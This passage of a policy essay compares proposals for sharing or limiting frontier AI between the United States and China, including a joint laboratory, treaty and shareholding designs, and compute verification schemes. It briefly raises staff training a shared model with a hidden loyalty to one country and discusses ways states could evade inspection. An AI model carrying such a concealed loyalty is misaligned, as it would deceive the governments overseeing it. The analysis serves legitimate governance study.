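In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose the most ambitious plan for sharing between rivals. They begin from the fact that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a state with the best model could erase its lead at once by giving the model to its rival. Neither state would then have a decisive advantage.

They think disarmament would be much harder to accept. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on food or schools, but a state that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. A simple promise to share every new model would fail too, because either state could secretly build a better one and share only the inferior model.

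They therefore propose a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world, so that each state could stay at the frontier by using its products. The laboratory would combine a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, and it would recruit the best researchers from both countries. It would train one base model, then train it further to produce a version for each country's politics and values.

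The two states would also split the computing power used to run finished models (inference compute) roughly equally. Otherwise, one state could have the same model as its rival but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

Goldstein and Salib do not specify where the chips would be or who would hold the weights. Those choices would largely determine what each state could do the day after a breach:

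| Arrangement | If the United States breaks the agreement | If China breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and chips in the United States, with remote access for China | China loses access and has no copy of the model | The United States keeps the model and the chips |
| Weights in both countries, most chips in the United States | China has the model but can run few copies | China can still run few copies, but it could pass the weights to others |
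| Weights and half of the inference chips in each country | Both states can go on running the current model | Both states can go on running the current model |
| Part of the weights in each country, with neither part usable alone | Neither state can restart the model unless it has secretly kept a full copy | Neither state can restart the model unless it has secretly kept a full copy |
| Weights and chips in a third country | The host decides whom to serve, if it can defend the site | The host decides whom to serve, if it can defend the site |

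Remote access would only share the benefits of AI, however generous the terms, because China would have nothing to fall back on if that access were cut off. Full copies of the AI and local chips to run it would give each state AI capabilities that the other could not switch off.

Even then, an equal split of inference compute might not leave the states equal after a breach, because the laboratory also needs chips for training. Suppose it has 300 units of compute, 100 for training and 200 for inference. If each country hosts half of the inference chips and the United States also hosts the training chips, the United States could seize 200 units and China only 100. The states could correct this by placing 150 of the inference units in China and letting the United States use 50 of them remotely. Each would still use 100 units for inference in normal times and would hold 150 after a breach.

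That balance would not last long if only one side could replace its chips. The United States and its allies dominate the production of advanced chips, so China's stock would age while America's improved. China would have to respond quickly to a breach, by building its own chips or by fighting while the two countries were still nearly equal. A breach that China noticed late would therefore be much more dangerous to it than an open one.

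Secret projects are therefore the plan's main weakness. A state could copy the joint laboratory's latest model, improve it in a hidden data centre, and pull ahead without matching the laboratory's whole effort. Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory's superior staff and funding to prevent this, but those advantages would not help much against a cheater that started from the same model. The two states would also need a way to find large hidden stocks of compute.

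Each side would also have to trust the base model. Staff from one country might train it to have a hidden loyalty to that country. Joint staffing would offer some protection, since researchers from both countries could watch the training. They would also learn the methods, and neither government could take that knowledge back. If one government suddenly expelled the other's researchers, everyone would know that something was wrong.

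The plan would require the leader to give up more than the follower, because a state may value its lead for its own defence. Goldstein and Salib's claim that peace only requires giving up "a shot at ruling the world" is therefore too simple. If the United States is ahead, giving China an equal model would remove its margin of safety against a rival it may not trust. American restrictions on exporting advanced chips show how far the country is from accepting such an exchange.

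### A treaty organisation on the Intelsat model

Other proposals would give foreign governments a share in an American-led project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on the precedent of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it chose to share ownership, largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

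In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. The rules kept the US share from falling below 50.5 percent, so the other members could not outvote it.

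It still needed another 12.5 percent of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required at least some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

The allies accepted American control partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later, which it did. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States' votes at 40 percent and took management of the system away from the American company COMSAT.

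Intelsat is a rare example of a leading state giving up control of an important technology as it had promised. But all parties had expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. A state that expected AI to make it steadily stronger would have much less reason to keep such a promise. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this difficulty and leave open whether any mechanism could hold a member to its commitments once it had a decisive advantage. Intelsat also brought together allies, while the Soviet Union started a smaller system of its own.

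MacAskill drafts a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to chip production, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would train frontier models for AI research only within the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

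The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, although companies could own shares without voting. Most matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 percent, barely enough. To pass a major decision, the United States would need the agreement of at least five of the eight other founders, and either nearly all of the founders' votes or some from later investors. No coalition could pass one if the United States opposed it.

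MacAskill proposes physical protections because the United States might ignore these votes after the project succeeded. The project would put half of its compute in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the technology allowed, it would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

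Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than one in use. The chips that run a model normally need its weights in usable form, so a host country could try to capture the weights from a working data centre. A kill switch would help only if the other founders used it in time and the host could not block their command. If the switch failed, the other founders would still have the compute on their own territory, but the host would have as much as all of them combined.

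Allies might have enough bargaining power to win terms like these. MacAskill suggests they could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that allies excluded from an American project could put such resources into a joint project of their own. This project would probably not be credible, according to the same work, but withholding the resources would slow the Americans either way. The threat would weaken once the United States had enough chips or could make its own.

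China would receive much less under MacAskill's plan. It could join as a later investor but not as a founder. If it stayed outside and stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get part of the 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing, half of which would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9 percent of the project.

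The members could take nearly all of this away, because they would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country was in good standing. The United States could veto a favourable decision. MacAskill hopes the benefits would discourage outsiders from racing or stealing the weights. The benefits might persuade a country with no serious AI programme, but they would not give a rival the independent strength that Justen thinks it may need.

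### Shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares on the stock market to investors around the world, including governments that are rivals of the host state. He suggests that any one country might buy as much as 20 percent. His main example is a single American company, but he also considers several competing companies and other host countries.

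Bostrom would allow several classes of share with different voting rights. In his illustration, every share gives the same right to profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone might be allowed to buy class A shares, while class B and C shares could be limited to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI.

A rival could therefore have a much larger share of the profits than of the votes. Suppose a company issues 999,000 class A shares and 1,000 class C shares, and China buys 200,000 of the class A shares. China would get 20 percent of the profits but only about 10 percent of the votes. The owners of the class C shares would have just over half of the votes and 0.1 percent of the profits.

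Bostrom wants to make it as difficult and unattractive as possible for the host state, the United States, to seize the company. The company would own the weights and could keep some of them, along with some of its data centres, in other countries. The US government would pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Wealthy and influential Americans would also own shares, giving them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

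That last protection might not cover Chinese investors. Rich Americans might defend the company but still accept a law that took shares only from Chinese investors, since their own investments would be safe. Property law is older and better tested than any new AI treaty, as Bostrom says, but the courts enforcing it here would belong to the state the investors feared.

He also describes a technical safeguard that is harder to evade than an ordinary kill switch. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would stop working if they received too few. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to halt the data centres. The United States would gain nothing by cutting the connection, because that would also stop the messages. It could still try to remove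 the safeguard from machines on its own soil, and how long that took would depend on whether the designers had built it into the chips.

Bostrom and MacAskill would both use dispersed data centres and remote shutdown to restrain the host state. MacAskill's plan lets allied governments vote on how the project uses AGI, whereas Bostrom's makes foreign governments shareholders in a company that the host state regulates. As host, the United States could forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, so China might own a fifth of a company whose most important products it could not buy. Most of the company's taxes would also go to the United States by default.

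Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects even if they trusted the United States to respect their shares. He claims only that a stake in the profits might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He argues that his plan would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation and would need less government money. He also thinks the United States and China are far from closing their national projects in favour of a joint one. Open investment is therefore the easiest of these designs to start, but it gives a rival the least protection if AI causes a large shift in power.

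### Arming a rival and spreading dangerous models

The most obvious objection to sharing power is that the recipient may use it against the giver. Sharing could also intensify a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a follower who would have stayed out decides it has a chance of winning. Justen sees a related danger in rewarding states for slowing their AI programmes. If they expect a reward, they may speed up first to improve their bargaining position.

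Goldstein and Salib would reply that sharing is meant to narrow the gap so that neither side can dominate the other. Their reply works best if both states receive each new model at the same time and neither can gain much by working alone. A single transfer of old technology to a state that kept racing would not prevent one side from dominating the other.

Sharing could also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Terrorists or criminals might steal a model from a recipient with poor security, and nobody can recall weights once copies have spread. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have helped nuclear weapons spread.

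Supporters of sharing propose controls in response. The leader could keep the model weights and offer monitored access, share compute only for running approved models, or provide narrow systems for defence against cyberattacks and disease. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could also check whether customers were using shared compute to train a dangerous model.

These controls make sharing safer for the leader but less reassuring to a rival, because a leader that can cut off a terrorist's access could also cut off China's for any other reason. Borrowing Bostrom's idea of divided keys could ease this conflict by letting a group of countries, rather than the leader alone, decide when to cut off access. The group would need to act quickly against real misuse and also resist pressure from the leader, and it might be hard to do both.

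Purely defensive help is more likely to satisfy both sides, since it could protect the recipient without giving it much to attack with. But few technologies are purely defensive. Justen warns that sharing better missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence, because a state that can block retaliation has less to fear from attacking first.

### Countries outside the bargain

A deal between the United States and China could leave everyone else dependent on both. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that all people have a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies, whether or not they helped to develop them. One of its examples is the obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than three generations to protect its business. The paper distinguishes this claim to material benefits from a right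 to decide how a technology is governed.

Earlier plans gave outsiders a larger role. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a single project under an international treaty, with a moratorium elsewhere and benefits for every member. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a collaborative that would develop or acquire AI for underserved countries. It also suggested that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind in the race. More recently, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combined payments and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

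The ownership plans do less for poor countries. MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. Bostrom similarly defends selling shares, although this favours people with money to invest. He points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership, whereas governments and charities could buy shares for the poor in the company he proposes.

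Rich countries' record on aid gives little reason to expect generosity. Only five of 31 developed countries met the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. They also note that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so cheap AI would not help them much without other investment.

Excluded states could also threaten the bargain. Russia, for example, has nuclear weapons and might fear a joint American and Chinese laboratory more than it feared either country alone. MacAskill and Hadshar say that members would need to share benefits with nuclear-armed outsiders to avoid becoming overwhelmingly dominant over them.

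### Promises the leader can take back

Justen lists several ways to make a promise to share more credible before any state has a decisive advantage. The United States could build a record of keeping smaller promises, accept international inspections and agree in advance to penalties, including the loss of assets held in escrow. He warns that a large enough power shift may make all of these measures ineffective. Rivals who expected such a shift might refuse a good deal for that reason alone.

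If the leader withdraws promised benefits, a recipient could be worse off than if it had never made a deal. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries that plan around such benefits become more vulnerable to their withdrawal. A rival that had closed its laboratories in exchange for access to American models, and then lost its researchers, would be in an especially weak position.

Justen suggests that the two sides could instead move in small, reversible steps. China might halt part of its AI programme but keep the staff and equipment, so it could restart if the United States broke its word. This protects China only if it can restart before the United States gains a decisive lead. If restarting took twelve months and the United States needed only six to gain that lead, the option would give China very little protection.

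Physical transfers are more reliable because the rival keeps the chips and weights if the leader breaks its word, but they lose value as newer models appear. The leader would have to keep sharing, or the rival would have to keep enough talent and chip production to improve its own copy. AI agents trained to obey a treaty could perhaps guarantee later deliveries, provided the leader could not retrain or replace them. Without such a guarantee, a rival should value a transfer by how long it could defend itself with what it already had, and heavily discount any deliveries due after that.

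## Verified limits on AI development

A secret project could undo any of the plans for sharing AI, or an agreement to slow AI down. Supporters of a slowdown have worked out in more detail how rivals might detect such a project. They also propose a different answer to the commitment problem, in which both states accept limits that stop either from gaining a decisive advantage, rather than promising not to misuse one. The limits are meant to make any shift in power slow enough for the states to keep bargaining.

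Two groups have published unusually detailed designs for an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Researchers at the other group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think superintelligence built with today's methods could lead to human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

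Both designs rely mainly on controlling compute. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that data and algorithms are easy to copy, but large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical hardware, which inspectors can find and count and governments can withhold.

### Plan A: slower development in public view

Plan A is a year-by-year story in which an American president offers China a deal in the late 2020s. It assumes that neither government trusts the other and that each will cheat if it can.

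Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would start by taking joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacturers can make them, including TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. The governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each side would send inspectors to check.

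They would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Sales records from the chip companies would help inspectors trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave as a reason for optimism that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies.

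The 98.5 percent figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet attempted such a search. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world total of 20 million, so 660,000 would be about 3 percent of the world's compute, twice the 1.5 percent that inspectors would miss under Plan A's forecast.

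Inspectors might still find many smuggled chips, and smuggled chips will be a much smaller share of the world's stock by 2029. But smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted. As Kokotajlo points out, the Chinese government may not know where all of these chips are, so it could not prove that it had no secret project even if that were true. He favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

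Once the two sides had found the chips, they would move them to licensed data centres that each could inspect, where devices would monitor how the chips were used. Alexander reports that this technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the first round of hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. That is $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle even if the estimate is several times too low. In the story, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two sides set up the system.

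Plan A's central rule would forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better versions of themselves. Developers would make the rule enforceable by publishing nearly everything that happened in their research data centres, including their models' design, their training methods and live logs of their experiments. They would keep model weights and customers' conversations private.

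Each country would regulate its own companies, but foreign governments and competing companies could see what those companies were doing and object. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could do a lot between visits or disguise dangerous training as harmless research. AI would improve at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when it would match the best human experts. The two countries would then pause until researchers knew how to make more capable systems safe.

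If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it. New chips might need codes sent regularly by the rival country to keep working, much like the data centres in Bostrom's plan. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China could build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo hopes this would let either side destroy chips with little loss of life and return both to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

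The AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. These numbers are personal judgements, but with the odds of adoption this low, he is clearly recommending the plan rather than predicting that it will happen.

### The MIRI agreement: a halt

Scher and colleagues would set limits on training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Their example figures are:

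| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

People could go on using existing AI models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt from the research limits.

Nobody would be allowed to keep a large group of chips outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues suggest a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This would support the limits on training, as a rough calculation shows. If an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 30 percent of that during training, 16 of them would take 24 days to perform 10²² operations and more than six years to perform 10²⁴. A small company could therefore illegally train a modest model in under a month, but it would need years to train one above the upper limit.

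Finding groups of chips this small would take a much more intrusive search than finding large data centres. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one side can demand when it suspects a violation. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Devices on the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

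Unlike Plan A, the agreement would ban much AI research, including any that advanced frontier AI or made violations harder to detect. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a limit on training alone would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues think the ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these researchers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

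The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up if both countries paused. The agreement therefore needs to cover the whole world. Members would use export controls against states that refused to join. They would respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could go further to disrupt a project approaching superintelligence.

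Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warn that advances in AI would make it less effective. They also acknowledge that it lacks political support.

### Checking a declared data centre

Under either design, inspectors must check that declared data centres are used as their owners claim, and must also look for undeclared ones. Engineers have made more progress on checking declared sites.

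*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a design from a workshop in Berkeley in which the owner of a data centre declares what its chips are doing and inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors attach devices to the existing equipment and use a separate group of computers, with tight limits on what information can leave it. One method, recomputation, is to record the data that passes between chips, repeat some of the declared work and see whether the results match.

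Inspectors would not need to repeat many tasks. Suppose the owner has lied about 1 percent of its tasks and inspectors repeat 300 chosen at random. The chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This assumes that the recording devices capture every task and that a false declaration always produces a mismatch. A cheater would therefore try to bypass the devices, for example with a hidden cable.

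Engineers have begun to test such equipment. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a startup, Lucid Computing, that has set up racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures, so these tests are more informative than a company's own demonstration. But a few racks are far simpler than a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who controls the building.

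*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey by Harack and colleagues, concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It predicts that they could verify rules for data centres within a few years, given enough investment, but that rules for AI in weapons would be much harder to check.

### Transparency and security

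A state that opens its data centres to inspectors also gives up secrets. The inspectors could learn about military work done on the same chips, and about how the state's best models work, which might help a rival build its own. Even a list of the data centres' addresses would be useful to a rival that later decided to attack.

Plan A accepts much of this loss by making research public. Companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo thinks publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen, and some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would be enough. The advantage of publication is that outsiders don't have to know in advance what to ask. An auditor who can only send a list of questions may never learn about a danger nobody thought of.

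The Berkeley design would protect secrets better, since inspectors would learn only whether the declared work matched the real work. AI inspectors might eventually do the same for more complicated questions. But both sides would have to trust the checking equipment. The inspecting state would worry that the owner had tampered with it, and the owner would worry that the inspecting state had used it to steal model weights.

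Publication also helps cheaters, because a hidden project can copy every idea the open projects publish. Plan A tries to limit this by getting most of its progress from additional chips, which a hidden project cannot copy, and by slowing the development of new algorithms. A state would have to trust that regulators could slow that development.

### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project modelled what China could hide if it began a year before the deal. According to its estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent effort would secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The middle estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The Plan A story assumes a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, which gives the following figures:

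| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Basis | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | Low estimate | 4.6 hours |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | The story's example of Chinese cheating | 1.9 hours |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | Middle estimate | 37 minutes |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | High estimate | 20 minutes |

The times assume the same chip speeds as before. By these estimates, the MIRI agreement would not work if a hidden project of this size existed, because the project could exceed the upper training limit many times a day. Such an agreement would have to begin before the world had so many chips, or a much larger share of them would have to be found.

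Under Plan A, a hidden project matters only if it can overtake the open ones. In the story, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so a hidden project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have 1.5 percent as much as all the open research. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team said that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

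How much this would slow the project depends on how closely progress follows compute. Suppose a leading company is one year from fully automating AI research when the deal begins. If the speed of research is proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the company's compute would need 30 years. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the project would need about five and a half years. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

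Five and a half years would end before the pause at expert-level AI had begun. But Kokotajlo has a good reply to anyone who thinks a hidden project could be this fast. If a small amount of compute could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months without a deal. Fear of small projects is therefore also a reason to fear the present race. His reply doesn't show, however, that inspectors could control such projects. If they couldn't, a rival would still have to decide whether to trust the deal.

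The commenter from the team put the chance that a hidden project would reach expert-level AI undetected by 2040 at about 10 percent. In the earlier example, a state that would lose 20 in a war and 200 under domination could tolerate a 10 percent chance of domination. The chance of domination here should be lower than that, since China might not cheat and expert-level AI might not let it dominate anyone. If the estimate is roughly right, the risk of a hidden project alone should not stop the United States from accepting the deal.

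A deal that slowed the Americans would benefit China whether China complied or cheated. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that, because of this benefit, China might gain from joining and cheating even if its secret project failed. But compared with joining honestly, cheating would add only a small chance of victory and a risk of exposure, so the incentive to cheat would depend mainly on how severe the punishment would be.

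### Proving that nothing is hidden

Inspectors can prove that a secret site exists by finding it, but they cannot prove that none exists. Suppose the United States starts with a 20 percent suspicion that China has a secret data centre, and a search would find such a site 70 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the suspicion should fall to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If a search had a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden site and found nothing, the probability that one exists would fall to about 2 percent. Repeated searches help less than these figures suggest if they all use the same methods, because the next satellite survey will probably miss a site that the first one missed.

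The larger a secret AI project is, the harder it is to hide. If each H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 500,000 of them needs 700 megawatts, as much as a fairly large power station produces. For this reason, the AI Futures Project imagined China hiding its project underneath a hydroelectric dam. More efficient chips would need less power, but a secret site would also need builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Chips eventually fail, so the project would also need replacements from factories that inspectors monitor.

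Better algorithms would gradually remove this protection. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could do in about eight months what now takes them more than six years. Alexander expects that within a few decades, a dangerous AI might need only the kind of hardware found in universities. He says that two states that did not trust each other could then no longer rely on verification.

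Research on algorithms is also much harder to detect than a data centre. A mathematician with a new idea may leave no evidence beyond some notes, and a government could secretly employ a few such people for years. MIRI's interviews would work best in a country where researchers could speak freely and leave safely. An inspector in China, or in a secret American programme, might speak only to people the government had prepared.

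In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one critic imagined how slowly regulators might react even to published research. In this scenario, an Indian company releases a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and academics begin to suspect that it also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, many of them busy with other complaints, such as bias. By the time it raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the technique, and no president wants a crisis over it. The critic doubts that this kind of oversight could cut the pace of algorithmic progress by more than half.

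The story is invented, but it illustrates a real weakness of transparency. Transparency lets governments see what companies are doing, but it doesn't make them agree that it is dangerous. A member of the Plan A team has reportedly accepted that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mostly on regulators rather than on transparency itself. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

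### Would either side punish an open breach?

A state might also break the agreement openly. Under Plan A, the other side could respond by destroying the violator's new data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has pointed out that this makes the threat weaker than nuclear deterrence. A government might accept a breach rather than wreck its own economy.

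The earlier reasoning about war applies here too. Suppose domination by China would be ten times as bad for the United States as losing its own new data centres. The United States should then destroy China's data centres only if it thinks the breach has more than a 10 percent chance of leading to domination. If the economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that losing the data centres would be half as bad as domination, the chance must exceed 50 percent. The growth that makes Plan A attractive therefore makes its main punishment less believable.

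Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous but thinks this is useful, because he doesn't want states to destroy data centres over a tariff. He expects them to settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy. But he also describes a case in which the cost would stop other countries from acting. A new American president believes that companies have found a safe path to superintelligence and lets them proceed. Other countries are unsure, but decide not to destroy their own economies to prevent something that will probably turn out well.

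If nobody destroyed the new data centres, the race would restart with far more compute than before. Kokotajlo says a state one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. Davidson proposes limiting the growth of compute and letting algorithms improve instead, so that companies would need years to build more data centres after a breakdown. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that this would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo finds the proposal reasonable, but points out that a state can destroy chips while nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks safer AI may need extra compute.

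I find Davidson's version more convincing as an agreement between rivals, because governments can count chips and watch factories, and a limit on them takes time to reverse. But algorithms will keep improving and making hidden projects easier, so the agreement would probably not last as long.

Some critics would go further and destroy the chip factories and their equipment. One participant in the discussion the AI Futures Project hosted thought it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train the most advanced AI again. Kokotajlo called destroying the factories plausibly as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden project would matter more if everyone else had stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects could speed up to stay ahead of it.

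### Who keeps the lead, and when a pause ends

Even with perfect verification, the two governments would still have to agree on what limits to accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A avoids a dispute over them by giving China much of what it would want, including American algorithms and time to catch up. Washington would probably refuse those concessions, but Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

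Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. That might reassure Washington, but some commentators in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubt that China would accept permanent inferiority. Kokotajlo also suspects that China's leaders currently believe time is on their side. They might become more interested in limits if they decided they could not catch up, but the United States would then have the least reason to slow down.

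Plan A should at least keep the gap between the two countries from widening quickly, because publication spreads new algorithms to both. An agreement that only froze AI development would leave the American lead in place, and either side could fear that the other would be more ready to race when the freeze ended.

The MIRI agreement has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a development project that the whole world could monitor. Under Plan A, the pause could also continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment.

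States could easily disagree about whether these conditions had been met. A state that expected to win a new race would be tempted to declare the problem solved, while its rival would have a reason to disagree regardless of the evidence. If both had to consent to ending the pause, either could prolong it to improve its position. A more exact test, such as safety trials that both sides had designed in advance, would reduce these risks, but nobody yet knows which trials would be good enough for superintelligence.

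The deal may also not last. The commenter from the Plan A team put the chance that it would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 percent. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before New START expired in 2026, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. The AI Futures Project has also run about ten role-playing exercises that began with a deal like Plan A. These generally went better than its other exercises, but in about two of them the players limited compute for several years, learned little about safety and then raced to disaster, in at least one case after a new American administration removed the limits. Role-play is weak evidence about real governments, but it illustrates why a change of leaders is as dangerous to a pause as to a promise of restraint.

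### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than either design requires. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and in November they made a statement on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

Each government can easily see whether the other attends talks or answers a message, but it is much harder to tell whether the other uses the incident channel honestly. If China reports nothing for a year, the United States cannot tell whether China had no incidents or kept them secret. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from growing into a crisis, because a state that has lost control of an AI system may want its rival to know that it did not order an attack.

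The statement on military decisions would be the hardest to verify. A state could show inspectors a weapon that waits for an officer's approval, then change the weapon's software the next day. Even if an officer approved every strike, an outsider could not easily tell whether the officer had considered the decision or just accepted the AI's recommendation. Inspectors would also need access to some of each country's most closely guarded systems.

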